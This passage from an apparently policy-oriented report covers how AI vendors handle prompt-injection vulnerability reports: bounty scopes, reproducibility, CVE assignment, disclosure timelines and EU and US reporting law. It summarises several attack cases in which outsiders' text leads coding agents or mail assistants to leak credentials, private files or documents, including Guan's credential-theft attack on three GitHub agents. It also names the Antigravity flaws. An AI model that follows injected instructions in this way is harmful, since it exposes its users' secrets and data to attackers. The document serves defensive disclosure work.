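A report can go unhandled because each of these parties can plausibly attribute the flaw to another. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which sets out how the company pays for reports on its consumer assistant, directs researchers to send flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. But the programme that OpenAI (2026) announced in March covers OpenAI's own products, such as its browser and ChatGPT Agent. An injection that works in Copilot because an OpenAI model follows it might qualify for neither programme. Microsoft's bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot also excluded insecure agents that customers had built, and LangChain's policy makes developers responsible for the permissions they grant. Each exclusion is reasonable on its own, but together they could leave a customer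 whose home-made agent forwards tax documents to an attacker with nobody to report the flaw to.

A flaw can also go unfixed when one company takes over another's code. In May 2025 the researcher behind the blog Embrace The Red reported several flaws to Windsurf, which makes a programming tool with a built-in agent. Google later paid some $2.4 billion for a licence to the code and released its own tool, Antigravity, based on it. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reports that Antigravity had several of the same flaws, including two that leaked private files. Another weakness, that Gemini models tend to follow text people can't see, dated from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. Google had not fixed it in the model or in the interface through which applications reach the model, so every application built on Gemini inherited it. Only Google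 could filter such text for all of these applications, though each vendor could do so for its own product.

### Why these reports are hard to confirm

Prompt-injection flaws are hard to classify, report and fix, partly because they often exploit probabilistic systems and lie outside the threats that security teams traditionally plan for, according to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025). Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, write that Google received over 140 reports on its generative AI products in a year. About one in six led to a change by the product team, a rate similar to that for Google's other software. Google's staff couldn't reproduce the bad behaviour in some reports that included a clear video of it. They couldn't tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken, or the attack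 worked about once in a hundred attempts.

Suppose it does work once in a hundred attempts, and a member of staff tries it 50 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61.$$

So Google will most likely not see the attack work and will close a correct report. Its staff would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

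The product can change before anyone checks a reported flaw. Brown and Jaycox write that closely related models respond differently, and that an issue may "disappear and reappear" as the training changes. A flaw that has vanished by the time of the check may return with the next model, and a vendor that closed the report without changing anything else has no protection against that. The user may also not know which model answered, since Anthropic, for example, sends some Fable 5.1 requests to an older model.

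A confirmed and patched flaw may still be exploitable in another form. LangChain's blocklist for model-written Python had this problem in 2023, and so does a filter that recognises the reported email. The vendor can show that this email no longer works, but that is a much weaker result than showing that no email can extract the tax documents.

### Which reports earn a bounty or a CVE

Vendors mostly judge an injection by its effect. Microsoft rates one as critical if it steals another user's data, or performs privileged actions in that user's name, without any user interaction. If the attack needs a click or more, the rating drops to important. By this standard, fixing EchoLeak's automatic leak but not the earlier version that needed a click would have lowered the severity by one level. Microsoft does not count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, and it assesses misleading content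 separately, without severity ratings.

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope for Google's AI bug bounty, but OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists among Google's qualifying examples an injection that summarises all of a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker. The two reports are consistent if Google excludes injections that only change what the model writes and pays for those that change or leak a victim's data. For excluded injections, *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) refers users to the feedback button in the product, because it records the model version and the context that Google's safety teams need.

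OpenAI's programme is the only one of these with a numerical threshold. An attacker's text must hijack a victim's agent, leading to a harmful action or a leak of sensitive data, and this must be reproducible at least half of the time. Anthropic receives reports through HackerOne, a platform that handles them for many companies. Its entry in this table describes a single decision from the case below and not a general rule:

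| Company | Injections that qualify | Main exclusions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot | Theft of another user's data, or privileged actions in their name | Attacks that affect only the attacker; leaked system prompts | Up to $8,000 for manipulating a model's responses, more if a better-paid category also fits |
| Google | Unauthorised changes to a victim's account or data; theft of data | Jailbreaks and content problems | Up to $20,000 for changes and $15,000 for theft |
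| OpenAI | Outside text that hijacks a user's agent | Jailbreaks; attacks that work less than half of the time | No amount in the announcement |
| Anthropic | Theft of a code repository's credentials, in one case | – | $100 in that case |

OpenAI's 50% threshold makes reports much easier to check, but it is a poor measure of danger. An email that succeeds against only 1% of assistants falls far below the threshold, yet it could still do great harm in a mass mailing. The result is also unreliable if the tester makes few attempts. In a test of ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times and so meeting the threshold.

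Two of Microsoft's exclusions could matter for a mail assistant. The consumer programme may pay nothing for a type of flaw that Microsoft is already working to mitigate broadly, and the bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot excluded flaws that Microsoft addresses only by changing the documentation. The Copilot bounty covered Outlook, but it ran only from 17 February to 18 March 2026 and was open only to participants in a hacking event. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* puts the rewards from one invitation-only AI event in Tokyo at over $400,000, while Google's total for AI-related flaws stood at over $430,000 in October 2025. People who find a flaw in their own mailbox can still report it, but most of the money seems to have gone to invited specialists.

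The purpose of a CVE, unlike that of a bounty, is to let everyone else know that the flaw exists. Cloud companies used to say nothing about flaws they had repaired on their own servers unless customers had to act. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft promised to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers have nothing to install. It cited a CVE programme rule that a company should assign an identifier if a vulnerability could cause significant harm, or if it requires action or a risk assessment by anyone else. EchoLeak, which Microsoft fixed on its own servers, has a CVE.

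### Three bounties and no advisories

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. These coding agents run in GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when somebody proposes a change to a project or reports a problem with it. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes how text from an outsider made each agent reveal access keys belonging to the project that used it. Johns Hopkins University researchers Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong helped Guan confirm the attack on the Google and GitHub agents.

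All three companies paid, including $1,337 from Google and $100 from Anthropic. According to an article republished by ThreatCluster, Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and first asked whether the attack could reach more sensitive data than Guan had shown. He demonstrated that it could. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, blocked one command that the attack had used, and added security advice to the documentation. It told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan objects that blocking one command leaves other ways to read the same keys, and recommends a list of permitted tools instead.

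GitHub first closed the report on Copilot, saying that the problem was a known issue without significant risk and that it had been unable to reproduce it. Guan then used the product's code to show that GitHub had built safeguards against this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500. In its final reply, the company called the exposure a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions.

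The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reported that none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, so users of older versions had no notice of the risk. This matters more here than for a purely hosted assistant, because a project may keep using an old version of such a tool until somebody changes its settings, and fixing the current version doesn't protect that project.

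The vendors have a partial defence. By default, GitHub Actions withholds a project's secrets from jobs started by changes that outsiders propose from their own copies of the code, so a project's exposure depended partly on its settings. A CVE also doesn't suit the general fact that models follow injected text, because it would apply to nearly every product and no version would ever be free of it. But Guan reported that, in particular tools, the part of the system that read outsiders' text could reach the keys, which is a specific flaw with a specific repair. And if exposure depends on settings, the project's owners have to assess their own risk, which is the second condition in the rule that Microsoft cited. The rule uses "should" rather than "must", and it applies only to what a company accepts as a vulnerability, so a company can avoid it by calling something a known limitation.

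Anthropic later treated a similar flaw differently. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* describes research presented in August in which text in a GitHub issue led to code execution and stolen credentials through Claude Code. Anthropic issued several patches while it was still in contact with the researchers, and eventually assigned the flaw CVE-2026-54316. Vendors can evidently assign a CVE to an injection flaw if they choose to. The series of patches suggests that the first fix was incomplete.

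### How long disclosure took

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publishing after a fix or on an agreed date. It took very different lengths of time in three cases from the earlier sections:

| Flaw | Private report | Fix | Publication | Report to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025, on Microsoft's servers | June 2025 | About five months |
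| The Gemini invitation attacks | February 2025 | By August 2025, on Google's side | August 2025 | About six months |
| LangChain's serialization flaw (CVE-2025-68664) | Early December 2025 | December 2025, in new versions of the package | Late December 2025 | About three weeks |

LangChain's maintainers had to correct a conventional programming error and could test the correction with ordinary code. Microsoft had to deal with an attack that crossed four safeguards, and Google with 14 scenarios across several products, so it would be unfair to conclude from LangChain's faster fix that its maintainers were more diligent. According to CyberScoop, a flaw in Antigravity was reported on 6 January 2026 and patched on 28 February, 53 days later.

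Fixes also reach users differently in each case. When Microsoft changes its servers, every customer gets the fix at once, so nobody is still running the old version when the flaw is published a month later. LangChain's patch protected only those who installed it. Its maintainers had to publish the flaw at about the same time as the new version, because developers wouldn't otherwise have known that they needed to update, and attackers could compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. The GitHub agents are closer to LangChain than to Copilot in this respect, but six months passed between the report to Anthropic and Guan's own publication.

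People outside the company can't reliably check the middle column for a hosted product. If a researcher repeats the original attack and it fails, the model may just have refused that wording on that day.

### Attack text, deadlines and flaws without a complete fix

Researchers differ in how much they publish. Guan released technical details and a demonstration for one of the three tools. Embrace The Red described five Antigravity flaws about a week after the product's release but withheld the attack text, saying it aimed to raise awareness and offer practical precautions. It held back further flaws until Google fixed them, declined to fix them, or let the disclosure deadline pass.

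Publishing the text lets others test their own products with it and can make the flaw harder for a vendor to dismiss. GitHub's first reply to Guan offers some support for this. Developers also need real examples to train classifiers, and Ravia called such examples scarce. But the same text may work on other products, and a reader could adapt a published email to one whose vendor has never heard of the attack. Code that exploits an ordinary bug stops working against anyone who has installed the patch, whereas one pattern of injection worked on agents from three companies.

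Withholding an attack's text protects some assistants more than others. Radware needed many attempts to find an email that worked reliably on Deep Research, so publishing it saved imitators some effort. But simple instructions worked best in CISPA's tests of real applications, and an attacker doesn't need published text to exploit an assistant that weak. A sensible compromise is to publish the stages, the permissions involved and the effect, and to share the wording privately with vendors and testers. An office can decide whether to disconnect its mail assistant without seeing the wording, but it needs to know that an incoming email could cause the assistant to access the tax documents.

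Vendors and researchers also dispute how long a flaw should stay private. Google pays rewards only to researchers who give it time to repair the flaw, though Brown and Jaycox insist that "we buy bugs, not silence" and that Google doesn't try to control what researchers disclose. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives those companies 90 days. Vendors can reasonably object that changing a model may take longer, and Kotsovinos and Flynn describe the remedy for content problems as long-term training across the whole model. A researcher can answer that a private report without a deadline may protect nobody. Preamble told OpenAI about prompt injection in May 2022, and Goodside, who had found the weakness independently, published examples in September.

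The dispute is sharper when a flaw has no complete fix, because the vendor can always say that work continues. Commentary republished by ThreatCluster complains that AI companies call a flaw in their own product "expected behavior" or a "by-design risk" and at most add a note to the documentation. The complaint is partly unfair, because companies can't make a model immune to prompt injection. They can, however, remove a tool or block a particular route by which data can leak. A deadline is therefore reasonable for the part that ordinary software controls, such as an image that loads automatically, even if no one can promise a date by which the model will stop following injected text.

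### Legal duties

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital elements, has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products since 11 September 2026. Under Article 14, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of such a vulnerability, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. The manufacturer must send these reports to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month.

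A flaw is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on somebody's system without permission. A demonstration on a researcher's own account doesn't count. Even if the duty had been in force, it would not have covered EchoLeak, which had no known victims, or the other product attacks that researchers carried out. The Act's wider requirements, which include a disclosure policy and public information about fixed vulnerabilities, apply from 11 December 2027.

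Whether the Act covers a hosted assistant depends on how the company supplies it. The Act covers software products and any remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and the product needs for one of its functions. It therefore probably covers an assistant in a phone app, desktop mail program or browser extension, including the servers that run the model, but probably not one that people use only through a website. The provider of a website-only assistant may instead have to report significant incidents, though not flaws, as a cloud service under another EU law, the NIS2 directive. Open-source software counts as a manufacturer's product only if somebody supplies it commercially, so it is less clear whether the Act covers a free framework.

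Data-protection law applies to hosted assistants regardless of how they reach the user. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation that decides how personal data is used must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. For the medical practice's mailbox, that organisation is normally the practice. A provider that processes the mail on its behalf must tell the practice about a breach without undue delay. A breach includes the loss or alteration of data, so an assistant that deletes patients' messages can cause one without leaking anything. In the United States, a medical practice covered by HIPAA must notify patients no later than 60 days after discovering a breach.

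These laws leave a gap. A researcher's working attack on a hosted assistant, with no known victim, need not trigger any of the duties above. If data is stolen, as it could have been through ShadowLeak, the practice may have no traces that would reveal the theft. In that case, its 72 hours begin only when the provider or someone else tells it.

### What to put in a report and an advisory

For ordinary bugs in its Chrome browser, Google now prefers short reports with little more than a way to reproduce the problem, according to SecurityWeek. A report on an injection needs more context:

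| Element of the report | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Product, version, time and conversation ID, and the model if known | Google could not reproduce behaviour that a video clearly showed |
| The number of attempts and of successes | Staff could not tell a rare success from a mistaken report |
| The user's exact request, the connected tools and the permissions | ShadowLeak's tests used a question that suited the attacker |
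| The effect on a second test account, with invented data | Microsoft excludes attacks that affect only the attacker |
| The safeguard that should have stopped the attack | GitHub closed the Copilot report until Guan showed which ones had failed |
| Results with other wordings, before and after the fix | Anthropic blocked one command and left others |
| A list of the other vendors informed | Flaws reported to Windsurf reappeared in Antigravity |
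| A proposed publication date | Users of the GitHub agents waited months for any notice |

Microsoft asks researchers to include the conversation ID in reports on Copilot, to help it assess them quickly. An office reporting a real attack rather than a test should send the original email through the vendor's private channel and remove other people's data from the rest of the report, because a careless report could itself disclose patients' mail.

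The vendor's advisory has different readers. They need to know whether they were exposed, what an attacker could have reached, and whether they have anything left to do. It should have a CVE even if the vendor has already repaired its servers, so that people can refer to the flaw and track it. It should separate what the repair guarantees from what it merely makes less likely, given how often a patch has stopped one wording and left the weakness. And since a customer of a hosted assistant may have no logs, the vendor should say whether it has searched its own, and for which dates. For an imaginary flaw in the mail assistant, that might come to this:

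> From 2 March to 14 April, an email from outside your organisation could cause the assistant to send the contents of other messages to an outside web address. Accounts with web browsing turned off were not affected. We have blocked requests to such addresses on our servers, and you do not need to install anything. If you run the assistant on your own server, you will need to update to version 4.2 or turn browsing off. The model may still follow instructions in an email, so it could still give you a false summary. We searched our request logs for the whole period and have notified the 12 organisations whose data left their accounts. We will repeat our tests each time we change the model.
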